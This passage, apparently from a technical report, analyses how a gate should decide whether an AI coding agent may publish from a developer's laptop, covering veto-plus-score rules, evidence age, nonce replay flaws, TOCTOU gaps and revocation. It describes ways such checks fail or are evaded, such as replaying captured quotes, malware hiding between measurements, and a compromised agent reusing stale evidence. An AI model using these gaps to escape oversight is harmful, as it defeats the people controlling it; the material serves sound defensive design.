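Defenders of scoring can accept most of this and still use a score, provided the gate applies veto conditions first and scores only the devices that pass them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a weighted sum over eleven kinds of failure, such as a wrong identity or a missing human approval, but permits its use for scoring risk only after the hard requirements are met. Besanson also accepts weighted sums for choosing among options that are already acceptable. CVSS itself contains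 a veto, because under NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* a flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit.

For the laptop, the rule might be:

allow = (hardware = 1) AND (OS ≥ 0.5) AND (compliance ≥ 0.5) AND (S ≥ 0.75)

A missing result fails its condition. The table compares publishing decisions under this rule and the alternatives.

| Results: hardware, OS, compliance | Weighted score alone | Hardware as multiplier | Minimums alone | Minimums, then score |
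|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75: publish | 0.75: publish | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.60: refuse | 0: refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.785: publish | 0.785: publish | Publish | Publish |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70: refuse | 0.70: refuse | Publish | Refuse |

The last row is the best argument for keeping a score. Each result just meets its minimum, so a list of minimums alone would let the agent publish from a laptop that is mediocre in two respects. The score catches this because it combines both weaknesses.

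Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, make a broader version of this argument. An agent may have permission to send email, but an email with financial projections to an outside recipient at an unusual hour is much riskier than an ordinary one. They argue that rules about single attributes miss such combinations, and propose a score that combines data sensitivity, irreversibility, departure from normal behaviour and fit with the assigned task. If an action scores high, the system further checks whether it matches the task instead of refusing it automatically. They describe their weights and thresholds as provisional and unvalidated.

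A plain weighted sum only partly answers their concern, because each attribute adds the same amount whatever the others are. The sum reflects how many things are unusual, but it can't represent two attributes that are harmless separately and dangerous together. A condition can, such as one that forbids emailing financial projections to outsiders, but only if someone has thought of the combination beforehand. The score is more useful when unusual attributes accumulate in combinations that nobody listed.

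Once the vetoes are in place, the score affects few decisions. A laptop that passes the minimums above scores at least 0.70, so the 0.75 threshold excludes only laptops that score between 0.70 and 0.75. If results were spread evenly over the permitted range, that would be about 6 per cent of the laptops that had passed the minimums. Poor weights, double counting or poor calibration could still lead to wrong decisions in that band, but they could no longer allow a laptop to publish after a total failure. If all three results are pass-or-fail, every laptop that passes the vetoes scores 1.00, so the company can drop the score.

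The company still has to choose which results have a veto, separately from choosing their weights. *AgentAudit* caps an agent's total at 30 out of 100 if any of three components scores 29.9 or less. One of the three, execution integrity, has a weight of only 0.06, but if everything else is perfect, lowering its score from 30 to 29.9 drops the total from 95.8 to 30. Tool correctness has a weight of 0.15 but isn't among the three, so an agent with zero for tool correctness and full marks elsewhere still gets 85.

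*Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for finding failures in records of agents' work, avoids the jump by capping the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical measure. If the company treated all three device results as critical, the laptop with results of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7 would score 0.6 and couldn't publish. The average would then never affect the score, because it can't be lower than the lowest result.

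Repairs also complicate the order of checks. Suppose the gate blocks a laptop because its patches are overdue, the management service installs a new kernel, and the laptop restarts. The patch result improves, but the new kernel has a different hash, which the verifier may not recognise yet. Besanson calls this coupling between controls and recommends repeating every check after a repair. Updating only the patch result would combine a new patch level with a boot measurement of the old kernel.

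No way of combining results can make up for a fault that none of them measures. Zabolotnii had a model from another vendor write 124 further cases without seeing the rules. The list of conditions and the tuned score each admitted 35 of the 79 harmful cases.

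## How old the evidence may be when the action runs

The publish policy sets conditions on three results, but each describes the laptop before the upload, and the laptop may have changed since. The gate therefore needs a limit on evidence age, the time between a measurement and the decision that uses it. This limit is the policy's freshness window. To enforce it, the gate or the verifier must establish when the measurement took place, and a timestamp from software on the laptop may be false.

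### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describes three ways to date evidence. With a timestamp, the laptop signs the current time together with its evidence, and the verifier subtracts that time from the time on its own clock to get the evidence's age. This method depends on the laptop's clock being accurate. An attacker who could set the clock forward by a day could sign evidence now and present it as new tomorrow. Many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and can't rely on the one outside. But each claim can have its own timestamp, so the boot record and the patch report in one message can have different dates.

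A nonce is an unpredictable value that the verifier sends for a single exchange. The laptop signs it together with the evidence, and the verifier checks that the returned value matches the one it sent. Because nobody could have known the nonce earlier, the signature must be newer than the nonce. The laptop doesn't need a clock, but the exchange takes an extra round trip and the verifier has to store each nonce until the answer arrives. A nonce also dates only the message as a whole, not each claim in it.

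With epoch identifiers, a central service broadcasts a new value at intervals, and every device includes the latest value in its evidence to show which period the evidence comes from. If the company uses one-minute epochs and also accepts the previous identifier, evidence can be almost two minutes old, plus any delay in delivery. The verifier doesn't have to store a separate value for each device, which helps with large fleets. Signing the broadcasts prevents an attacker from forging them, but an attacker who delays them can still make the verifier accept evidence from a past epoch after the device has been compromised.

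A nonce is useful only if the verifier compares the one it sent with the one in the evidence. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that Veraison, an open-source verifier, sent a nonce for each session and repeated it in the attestation result, but its two components for TPM evidence never compared it with the nonce inside the quote. Anyone who had captured a good quote could replay it later and get an affirming result, as long as the key and the expected measurements stayed the same. Sokolov confirmed this by testing one component with a software-emulated TPM and reading the source code of the other. Veraison's components for three other kinds of hardware did compare the nonces.

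The fix makes the nonce in the quote available to the verifier's policy and adds a rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both parts, the verifier rated the same quote affirming in its own session and contraindicated in a later one. A change proposed to Veraison in July 2026 includes only the first part. A company that uses such a verifier should replay an old quote as a test, because the nonce printed in the result doesn't show that the verifier checked it.

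### A new signature over old measurements

Even a correctly checked nonce dates the signature, not the measurement. The IETF document warns that a device may have generated the values in its evidence long before signing them, and gives boot-time values as an example. For a nonce exchange, it calculates the age of a value as

age of value = (time of result − time nonce sent) + (time evidence signed − time value generated)

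Suppose the laptop started at 9:00 on Monday and the agent asks to publish at 14:00 on Thursday. The verifier sends a nonce and finishes checking the new quote two seconds later. The quote is at most two seconds old, but the startup measurement it contains is 77 hours old. A policy based only on the quote's age would treat Monday's measurement as two seconds old. Calculating the measurement's age also requires times supplied by the laptop, so the verifier has to decide whether it can trust them.

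The new quote is still useful because it covers the TPM's registers as of Thursday. If someone restarted the laptop with an altered kernel on Wednesday, Thursday's quote would reveal it, but a quote saved on Monday would not. If the laptop also measures files as it loads them, the new quote covers those too. But an attack on the running kernel can leave the registers unchanged. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that practical attestation must cover the changing properties of a running system.

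Ages also add up along the passport route, where the laptop stores an attestation result and presents it later. If the verifier accepts evidence up to five minutes old and the gate accepts results up to five minutes old, the gate may act on ten-minute-old evidence without either service breaking its own rule. The draft by Voit and colleagues addresses this by requiring enough information to calculate the time between the verifier's proof of freshness and the gate's. If the gap is large or uncertain, the gate should treat the device as having no claims, which means a refusal under the publish policy. The draft doesn't specify how large a gap is too large or how a verifier should withdraw its confidence in a result.

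### Between the check and the upload

The laptop can change just after it is measured, however short the window. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to the IETF document, such a change is always possible, so the goal is only to narrow the gap between measurement and use to what the relying party will tolerate. The document also advises checking the result's age when the operation runs, since a result that was fresh when it arrived may have expired by then.

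Suppose the laptop supplies new evidence every five minutes and the gate accepts it until the next evidence arrives. If requests come at random moments, the age of the evidence is spread evenly between zero and five minutes, with an average of 2.5. A developer might publish once in five minutes, but an agent that acts every two seconds can take 150 actions on the same evidence. If malware takes over at a random moment, the agent can take 75 more actions on average before new evidence is collected, or almost 150 if the takeover happens just after the last collection.

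Few of an agent's normal actions are high-risk, but a compromised agent could turn all 150 actions into publish requests. A freshness window that seems short for a person can therefore be long for an agent. The company can limit how many times an attestation result is used as well as how long it stays valid, for example by accepting each result for only one publish request.

The window also has to be slightly longer than the attestation interval. If a laptop is measured every five minutes and the gate takes three seconds to decide, the evidence can be five minutes and three seconds old by the time the gate decides. With a window of exactly five minutes, the gate would sometimes refuse a healthy laptop.

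Measuring more often doesn't catch everything either. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) point out that a measurement gives no information about the device's earlier state. Malware can therefore install itself, do its work and erase itself between checks. Unannounced checks don't solve this, because malware may detect the incoming request and erase itself then.

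Their remedy is a small piece of hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed. The next attestation covers this record, so the verifier learns how long the program has been in its present state. They designed it for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. A laptop loads and updates programs constantly, so a single date of last change would mean much less. Its TPM offers a partial substitute, because software can't remove a measurement from the registers without a restart. If the laptop measured the malware's file when loading it, the measurement would remain after the file was deleted. Malware that never loaded as a measured file would leave no measurement.

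Agents create a similar gap when they check something with one tool call and act on it with a later one, because it may change in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this problem, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on it in its survey. One remedy in *Mind the Gap* is to fuse the two tools, which removes the time the model spends reasoning between them. For the publish action, this means that the gate, not the agent, checks the laptop's health and uploads in one step, much as EBL-Core requires. Fusing shortens the gap but can't close it, since the laptop is a separate machine and can change while the gate is working.

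### A score is only as recent as its oldest input

Suppose the gate computes a trust score at 14:00 from a TPM quote that is 30 seconds old, a patch report that is an hour old and a compliance record that is eight hours old. The software stamps the score 14:00. That is when it did the arithmetic, but part of the score describes the laptop at 6:00. If someone disabled the antivirus software at 7:00, recalculating the score every second wouldn't reveal it. The age of a score is therefore

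age of score = greatest age among its inputs

which here is eight hours. Even that may be too low. If the compliance record includes BitLocker's state at the last boot, part of it dates from Monday.

The same problem arises when several verifiers contribute to one result and a lead verifier signs it. Voit and colleagues say it is an open issue which proof of freshness should apply in that case. Using the lead verifier's signing time would hide the age of the older parts.

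A single five-minute window on the oldest input would be safe but impractical. Few companies collect patch reports every five minutes, and patch levels don't change that fast. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol for compliance evidence, instead sets a maximum age for each source, type of evidence and level of risk. It counts from the time someone observed the fact, not from the time someone signed or processed it. For the publish action, the company might set these limits:

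| Evidence | Age when the gate decides | Greatest age allowed for publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the TPM quote | 30 seconds | 1 minute | Accept |
| Boot measurements in the quote | 77 hours | 7 days | Accept |
| Patch report | 1 hour | 24 hours | Accept |
| Compliance record | 8 hours | 4 hours | Refuse until a new report arrives |

The limits are illustrative. For reading code, the company might accept a day-old compliance record. *Provable Compliance* also lets an event shorten the limit, so an antivirus alert could make the gate immediately stop using the last compliance record. If a source is unavailable, the protocol applies a rule chosen in advance, such as holding the action for review, and never treats the earlier result as current.

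To apply separate limits, the gate needs the time each result was measured. For compliance, it therefore has to read the time of the last report as well as the flag.

### Hard cut-offs and decay

With a hard cut-off, evidence counts in full until it reaches the limit and then not at all. A laptop that could publish at four minutes and 59 seconds is refused two seconds later, although nothing about it has changed. Decay seems more natural because it lowers the score gradually as the evidence ages:

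score after t minutes = starting score × 2^(−t / half-life)

The gate still has to compare the decayed score with a threshold, so each laptop still reaches a moment at which it loses the right to publish. That moment comes after

time allowed = half-life × log₂(starting score / threshold)

With a ten-minute half-life and a threshold of 0.75, a score of 1.00 takes about 4.2 minutes to fall to the threshold, and a score of 0.85 takes about 1.8 minutes. The laptop in the earlier example, which scored 0.785, has about 40 seconds. Decay therefore sets a hard cut-off that comes sooner for laptops with lower starting scores. A company might want this because laptops with known faults then have to supply new evidence more often.

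The drawback is that one number now represents both the condition of the laptop and the age of the evidence. A score of 0.76 could belong to a mediocre laptop measured a moment ago or to a perfect one measured four minutes ago. The first laptop needs repair, while the second only needs a new measurement. A gate that uses decay should record the laptop's condition and the age of the evidence separately.

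Any particular half-life is also hard to justify, because it reflects how cautious the company wants to be rather than how fast laptops are compromised. If the score were the probability that a laptop is sound, a ten-minute half-life would mean that half of all sound laptops become compromised within ten minutes, which is implausible.

Applying decay to the total score also treats every input as if it aged at the same rate. The company could give each input its own half-life, but then strong results could make up for an expired one. If the other two results stay perfect, the score never falls below 0.75, however old the compliance record gets. That is the score of a laptop that fails compliance outright, and the agent can still publish. With a separate age limit on compliance, the gate would block the action.

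### The vehicle-to-infrastructure experiment

The most detailed measurements of how evidence age and decision time interact come from road traffic. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that requests a green light as it approaches an intersection. A roadside computer has to decide before it is too late for a signal change to help.

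A driving simulator supplied the vehicle and the intersection, but the security equipment was real. A microcontroller acted as the vehicle's on-board unit. The roadside computer had a physical TPM and ran Linux with Keylime, an open-source verifier that requests TPM quotes at regular intervals and compares the files the computer has loaded with an approved list. When a request arrived, the roadside computer checked the on-board unit against a table of known units, then retrieved Keylime's latest result for the roadside computer itself, because a compromised computer could grant any request.

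The decision rule uses three times: when the evidence was generated (t_a), when the vehicle made the request (t_r) and when the computer decided (t_d). The time budget D is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, and F is the freshness window. The computer grants the request only if

(integrity check passes) AND (t_d − t_r ≤ D) AND (t_d − t_a ≤ F)

An ordinary gate answers yes or no, but this rule has four outcomes, which the computer tests in this order:

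| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DENY-INTEGRITY | The integrity check failed |
| DENY-STALE | Integrity passed, but the evidence was too old |
| DENY-LATE | Integrity passed and the evidence was fresh, but the decision took too long |
| PERMIT | All three requirements held |

Without extra network traffic, 50 requests took 423 milliseconds on average. Ninety-five per cent finished within 559 milliseconds, and the slowest took 624. Asking Keylime for its verdict accounted for only 33 milliseconds of the average because Keylime had already collected the evidence, so that figure excludes the time needed for a new quote.

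Nikou and colleagues then calculated where the rule could be met. They combined four distances, three speeds and five evidence ages, ranging from brand-new to a full attestation interval old, which gives 60 operating points. A point counted as feasible if at least 95 per cent of the measured decision times would satisfy the rule. They set the freshness window equal to the time budget, so the computer never relied on evidence older than the time the vehicle had left. The distance a vehicle needs is then

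distance = speed × (0.559 seconds + age of the evidence at the request)

| Attestation interval | Feasible points | Distance needed at 110 km/h with the oldest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 54 of 60 | 32 m |
| 1 s | 52 of 60 | 48 m |
| 2 s | 46 of 60 | 78 m |
| 5 s | 35 of 60 | 170 m |
| 10 s | 24 of 60 | 323 m |

Keylime was configured with a two-second interval and tolerated gaps of up to ten seconds before treating the source as unresponsive. Increasing the interval from two seconds to ten eliminated 22 feasible points. Keeping it at two seconds but making every decision five times slower eliminated 19. An administrator can change the interval in a settings file, but decision time depends on the hardware and the network.

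The paper also proves that a badly chosen freshness window can hide late decisions. Suppose the evidence existed before the request arrived, so t_a ≤ t_r. If the decision is late, then t_d − t_r > D. If the freshness window is also no longer than the time budget, so F ≤ D, then

t_d − t_a ≥ t_d − t_r > D ≥ F

The age of the evidence is therefore at least the time the decision took, and it also exceeds the freshness window. Because the computer checks for staleness first, it reports every late decision as stale. It can report DENY-LATE only when the window is longer than the budget, or when it obtains new evidence after the request.

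A publish gate that waits for a person's approval should obtain the laptop's quote after the approval. Suppose the company gives the developer five minutes to approve a release, but the laptop supplied its quote before the request and the freshness window is two minutes. A developer who approves after three minutes is on time but still gets a refusal. If the developer takes six minutes, the log shows stale evidence, and an administrator might respond by measuring laptops more often, though the actual cause was the slow approval.

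These numbers don't apply to publishing, because a gate can hold an upload for a few seconds while it obtains new evidence, but a vehicle can't wait. The experiment was a pilot with one vehicle at a time and no language-model agent. The evidence ages are calculated from the interval, because Keylime reported its last successful check only to the nearest second. The time budget is also generous, since it includes no time for the signal to change.

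On the real equipment, the team tested an unknown on-board unit and an altered file on the roadside computer, and the original yes-or-no gate refused both. They derived the stale outcome from the interval and observed no late decisions. Keylime ran on the computer it was checking, so an attacker in full control of that computer could have ignored the verdict. Heavy network traffic raised the average decision time to 539 milliseconds, but the size of the increase is uncertain because there were only seven such runs.

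### A new measurement for each action

Instead of relying on a freshness window, the gate can request evidence when the action needs it. After the developer approves the release, the gate sends the laptop a nonce. The laptop's TPM signs a quote that covers the nonce and the archive's hash, much as in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The verifier checks the quote, and the gate then uploads the archive. The signature is only seconds old at that point, and the laptop can't reuse it for another release.

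The test machine most like a developer's laptop is the desktop in *TPM-Attest* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating in Linux games. Its log of loaded files had about 8,000 entries, and the first attestation took 15.0 seconds, mostly to read the log. Later attestations reused that work and took 2.98 seconds, including 2.10 for the TPM to produce the quote. These are averages over 50 runs on one kind of TPM. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) measured about 0.55 seconds for a quote from a hardware TPM in a server, so the delay varies considerably between machines.

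A three-second wait for a new quote hardly matters for a release that also waits for a person. It matters more if the gate requires a new quote for every tool call. An agent that makes 300 calls a day would wait about 15 minutes in total, and one that acts every two seconds would slow to one action every five. If the company requires a new quote only for the first agent's two publish requests that day, that agent waits six seconds in total. A freshness window is a reasonable choice for the other 298 calls.

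Cloud machines can be much faster. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured about 4 milliseconds of added delay per connection on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. The hardware may still handle requests one at a time. In the tests in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), each report took about 4.4 milliseconds, so the last of ten simultaneous requests waited about 44 milliseconds. If a laptop's TPM needed 2.10 seconds per quote and also handled requests one at a time, the last of ten agents would wait 21 seconds.

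Attestation takes longer when it has to cover more than the machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured 1.16 seconds to attest a confidential virtual machine and its graphics processor. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. The paper suggests caching the reports to avoid most of this delay, but a cached report is evidence collected before the action, so it needs an age limit. Caching also rules out a new nonce for each action, because a server can cache a quote only if nobody requests a challenge (*Proof of Cloud*).

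A new quote doesn't update the other inputs. The compliance record is still eight hours old, and the boot measurements still date from Monday. The gate can request a new compliance report through the management service and hold the upload until the report arrives. Only a restart will produce new boot measurements, so the company has to decide how many days a laptop may run without a restart before the agent loses the right to publish from it.

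## What short validity periods cost

A five-minute validity period gives malware on the laptop less time to exploit an attestation result than a one-hour period does. But the laptop has to renew the result twelve times as often, and a renewal can fail on a healthy machine because of a lost connection, a busy verifier or a software update that the verifier doesn't recognise.

### The arithmetic of renewal

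Suppose the coding agent works on one job for eight hours and needs a valid attestation result throughout. With a five-minute validity period it needs 96 renewals, counting the one at the start. If each renewal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n renewals

chance of at least one failure = 1 − pⁿ

The results for p = 99.5 per cent are:

| Validity period | Renewals in eight hours | Chance of at least one failure |
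|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 91% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 15% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 4% |

To bring the five-minute figure down to 1 per cent, the success rate would have to be about 99.99 per cent.

The 99.5 per cent is an assumption, and security tests rarely measure the real rate. *TPM-Attest*, for example, ran 500 attestation sessions with five kinds of tampering and rejected every one. All 500 involved tampering, so the test gives no estimate of how often a healthy machine fails. A company can measure this by running renewals for a few weeks without enforcing the result.

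Retries help greatly when failures are brief and unrelated. Suppose the laptop starts each renewal after four minutes, which leaves a minute to try again. It now needs 120 renewals in eight hours, but each one fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.0025 per cent of the time. The chance of an interruption during the job drops from 38 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, lower than with hourly renewals and no retry.

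Renewals fail together during a shared outage, which violates the independence assumption. Suppose every failure comes from a verifier that is down for 40 minutes in every 8,000, or about once every five and a half days. The average failure rate is still 0.5 per cent, but an eight-hour job now has about a 6 per cent chance of at least one failed renewal with a five-minute period and 4 per cent with a one-hour period. The advantage of the longer period is therefore much smaller than in the table.

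Short validity periods also make verifier outages more disruptive. If the verifier is down for 40 minutes, no laptop in the company can renew its result, and retrying a minute later fails too. Five-minute results all expire within the first five minutes, whereas with one-hour results and evenly spread renewals, a third of the laptops still have a valid result when the verifier comes back.

### How often each source can supply something new

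A short period is useful only if the source can supply new evidence that often. If a source produces new evidence at fixed intervals and requests come at random moments,

share of requests with acceptable evidence = freshness window / time between new evidence

as long as the window is the shorter of the two. Suppose the management service collects a compliance report every eight hours. A four-hour limit on the compliance record then blocks half of all publish requests, and a five-minute limit blocks 99 per cent, unless the gate can request a new report and wait for it.

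A company can avoid these refusals by applying the five-minute limit only to its own token and ignoring the age of the report. The gate then issues a new token every five minutes from the same eight-hour-old report. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't help the gate detect changes to the laptop any sooner.

Apple's attestation has the tightest limit. As of September 2025, Apple allowed one new attestation per device every seven days through its device information query, because each one uses resources on the device and on Apple's servers. With a five-minute validity period, at most one of the 2,016 periods in a week can begin with a new attestation. If the management service leaves out the freshness code, the Mac returns a cached attestation, so a company could collect the same certificate every five minutes and learn nothing new.

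Apple also advises against requesting a new attestation as soon as each week is up. It recommends requesting one when the device's properties have changed, for example after an operating system update, and occasionally at random to catch a compromised device that misreports its properties. For a Mac, the gate can require a signature from the hardware-bound key at every publish request, but it has to rely on attested security settings that may be a week old or more.

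A TPM has no such quota. The desktop in *TPM-Attest* took about three seconds for each attestation after the first, so renewing every five minutes would keep it busy for about 1 per cent of the time. It couldn't have met the two-second interval on the roadside computer in the vehicle study.

Play Integrity verdicts come from Google's servers, and Google limits how many requests an app can make. A company with 500 phones that requested a verdict every five minutes would make 144,000 requests a day. If it requested one only when a developer approved a release, and each developer approved two a day, it would make 1,000.

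| Source | New evidence | Effect of a five-minute period |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | Every few seconds | Works for the signature; boot measurements still date from the last start |
| Apple attestation | Once a week per device | Impossible if it applies to the attestation, nominal if it applies to a token |
| Compliance record | When the laptop next reports | Nominal unless reports are equally frequent |
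| Play Integrity | On request, within the app's allowance | Possible, but costly for a large fleet |

### When a renewal fails

When a result expires, the gate can refuse all actions, keep accepting the old result, or allow only low-risk actions such as reading code. The best choice depends on why the renewal failed.

| Cause | Refuse everything | Accept the old result | Allow only low-risk actions |
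|---|---|---|---|
| Result expires between two uploads | Leaves half a release on the registry | Completes the release on old evidence | Leaves half a release on the registry |
| Laptop asleep or offline | Costs a few seconds after waking | Accepts a laptop that nobody has checked since it slept | Lets the agent read while renewal runs |
| Clock error | Can stop every laptop at once | Removes the time limit | Keeps work going while someone finds the fault |
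| Many renewals at once | May add retries to the queue | Lets evidence age by a few more minutes | Leaves the verifier free for publish requests |
| Verifier outage | Stops all work behind the gate | Rewards anyone who can cause an outage | Delays releases |

Suppose an agent has to publish a library and then a plugin that needs the new version. It uploads the library, runs the plugin's tests for twelve minutes, and finds that its attestation result has expired. Users can already download the library, and the old plugin may not work with it. Allowing only low-risk actions after expiry doesn't help, because publishing the plugin is high-risk.

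The gate should therefore check before the first upload that the result will remain valid until the last upload. Better still, it can require the agent to finish all tests and hand over both archives first, then make one decision and upload them one after the other. If malware takes over the laptop between the two uploads, it can't alter an archive that the gate already holds. Ganesan instead avoids mid-task expiry by giving cloud agents a credential that lasts for one task. But a task can run for hours, which gives a compromised agent more time to use the credential.

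A sleeping laptop is mostly harmless, since any agent running on it has stopped too. The risk comes when the laptop wakes and the agent sends a request before the renewal is complete, so the gate should hold that request for a few seconds. An offline laptop can't reach the gate to publish. Monitoring does need adjustment, because a verifier that polls each machine can't distinguish a sleeping laptop from one on which an attacker has stopped the attestation program. The ten-second limit from the vehicle study would raise an alarm whenever a developer closed their laptop for lunch.

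Clock errors matter more as the validity period gets shorter. If the gate's clock runs two minutes ahead of the verifier's, a one-hour result lasts 58 minutes, but a five-minute result lasts only three. A gate whose clock is six minutes ahead rejects every five-minute result on arrival. A company can allow leeway of, say, 30 seconds, but has to count it as part of the validity period.

Measuring with a single clock avoids much of this. In their vehicle study, Nikou and colleagues calculated every duration except the age of the evidence from two readings of one clock. When the time of the evidence was unavailable, they recorded that time as missing, because filling in the current time would have given the evidence an age of zero. A gate can similarly use its own clock to record both when it sends a nonce and when the answer arrives.

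Renewals also tend to bunch, for instance when everyone starts work at nine or when a verifier recovers from an outage. With 2,000 laptops and a five-minute period, the verifier receives about seven requests a second on average. If all 2,000 requests arrive at once and the verifier can handle 20 a second, the last laptop waits 100 seconds. If the laptops give up after 30 seconds and try again, the verifier may spend its time on requests they have already abandoned. The usual remedy is for each laptop to renew at a random moment near the end of its period. Spread over the last minute of a five-minute period, the 2,000 requests arrive at 33 a second, which is still too many for this verifier. Spread over the last twelve minutes of a one-hour period, they arrive at about three a second.

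Accepting old results for publishing during a verifier outage is dangerous if the gate relies on the laptop to report the outage. On the passport route, the laptop contacts the verifier, so malware can block that connection and report that the verifier is down. The gate should accept an outage as the reason for an old result only if its own attempt to reach the verifier has failed. Even then, the outage gives no information about the laptop, so publishing should normally wait while reading continues. For an urgent security fix, the company could let a named person authorise an exception for one archive, and record it.

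Refusing hardware that fails a check is easier for a cloud operator. Peters and Almasi (2021) describe IBM's cloud, where hardware must pass a check by Keylime, the open-source verifier used in the vehicle study, before it runs any customer's work, and the checks continue during normal operation. An operator with thousands of similar servers can usually move work to another one, while a developer may have only one laptop that meets the publish policy.

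The response can also become stricter as failures continue. Apple suggests that a failed or unexpectedly stale attestation should lower a device's trust score. The company managing the device can then deny it access, flag it for investigation, or even wipe it and revoke its certificates. A network fault can cause a failed attestation, so wiping a laptop after a single failure would be too harsh.

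### Keylime and ordinary software updates

Renewals can also fail because a company updates its machines. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 case study by Ruffin and colleagues, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*. The study examined Keylime with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system loads them. In the experiments, unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked. The study also found ways for attackers to evade the file measurements.

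The false alarms come from how Keylime recognises good software. Its documentation describes a runtime policy, in its most basic form, as a set of hashes of untampered files. An update replaces some of those files with versions that have different hashes. Until someone adds the new hashes to the policy, the verifier can't distinguish an updated program from one that malware has replaced.

The scale of the problem depends on how late the new hashes reach the verifier. Suppose an update reaches a company's 2,000 Linux laptops evenly over 24 hours, and the verifier gets the new hashes six hours after the first installation. About 500 laptops fail attestation in that time, each for three hours on average. If two of the 2,000 are compromised and also fail, fewer than one alarm in 200 is genuine. Administrators who see this every week will probably start to dismiss the alarms. A retry doesn't help,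 because the laptop sends the same unfamiliar hash each time, and a longer validity period only postpones the failure.

The remedy in the case study is to generate the policy dynamically. According to Sasaki and colleagues, this mitigates the problems, but the checks still rely on continuous online monitoring. The new hashes should come from the software supplier's packages and not from the laptops, since a list compiled from the laptops could include malware already on them. If the company distributes updates from its own server, it can hold each one until the verifier has the new hashes, which removes the gap but delays the patch.

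The verifier has to keep accepting the old hashes for a while, or it will refuse every laptop that hasn't installed the update yet. But the old files may contain the flaw that the update fixes, so the publish policy should have a separate condition on patch level, with a date after which the old version no longer passes.

Practitioners regard updates as an open problem. In *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025) say that remote attestation needs methods for handling updates, easier policy generation and clearer results before it is feasible in practice. They also mention that the tools are hard to adapt to places with limited network connections.

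Attestation software can itself cause false alarms. Srot reported in *agent fails IMA attestation when one scripts is executed quickly* that machines running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 could fail Keylime's check when one script ran quickly after another. Red Hat has since fixed the fault, but a similar one could affect coding agents more than people because agents often run scripts in quick succession.

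### Revocation messages

The company can cancel a result when something goes wrong instead of waiting for it to expire. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a policy violation on a server in under a second by checking its file measurements and TPM quote. It then notified the other servers, which stopped accepting the key that the affected server used for encrypted connections. The whole process took about three seconds. Keylime collects quotes at intervals, so a company should also allow for the wait until the next one.

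For a company laptop, messages must pass between products from different vendors. The OpenID Shared Signals standard supports this by letting one service notify another of security events, such as a cancelled login. In the example, the management service could notify the gate when the laptop stops complying, and the gate would immediately discard the laptop's attestation result.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator both sends and receives Shared Signals messages. If the company's login service revokes the agent's access, the authenticator receives a message and destroys the corresponding keys. If the laptop fails a new attestation, the authenticator sends a message and the agent's credential is revoked. A gap in the signed record of the agent's actions also revokes the credential. These messages allow a credential on a laptop to last until its mandate expires, but no one has yet measured how fast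 or how reliably they would arrive.

Suppose the company uses one-hour results together with revocation messages. If 99 per cent of messages arrive within three seconds and the rest never arrive, a result survives the detection of a problem by about 21 seconds on average:

0.99 × 3 seconds + 0.01 × 30 minutes ≈ 21 seconds

With five-minute results and no messages, the average is two and a half minutes, and the laptop has to renew twelve times as often. However, the one-hour result has a longer worst case. If the message is lost, it can remain valid for the full hour, compared with five minutes for the shorter one. An attacker who can block messages could cause this deliberately, so the company should send them between servers and not through the laptop.

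Another problem is that the gate receives nothing both when the laptop is healthy and when the connection has failed. The management service can send a signal every 30 seconds to confirm that the connection works, and the gate can stop publishing if several are missing. This again imposes a short time limit, but on one connection between two servers instead of on 2,000 laptops that sleep and travel. Ganesan includes a similar signed signal from the authenticator, so an administrator who stops it leaves a detectable gap.

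Revocation helps only with problems that someone detects. Malware that changes nothing the company monitors triggers no revocation message, so the result stays valid until it expires. A company that relies on revocation therefore still needs an expiry time, although it can set a longer one.

### Keys that work only while a condition holds

A condition-bounded credential works only while a stated condition holds, such as "this laptop started approved software". TPM sealing is an existing example. As Sasaki and colleagues describe it, the TPM ties sensitive data to chosen register values and releases the data only when the machine matches the expected state. If someone starts the laptop with an altered kernel, the registers differ and the data stays locked. Because the check happens inside the laptop, it still works during a verifier outage, and nothing needs to be renewed.

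Once the TPM releases a sealed secret, such as a signing key, into ordinary memory, malware can copy it, and the copy still works if the register values later change. The TPM has to check the registers each time the key is used, so the key must stay inside the TPM and signing must happen there.

Even then, the TPM can check only what its registers contain, so the key could keep working after an attack on the running kernel. The TPM also has no access to the compliance record, so it can't lock the key when the management service reports an antivirus fault. A legitimate kernel update also changes the registers, which locks the key unless the company has approved the new values in advance. A developer who is travelling may then have no way to unlock it.

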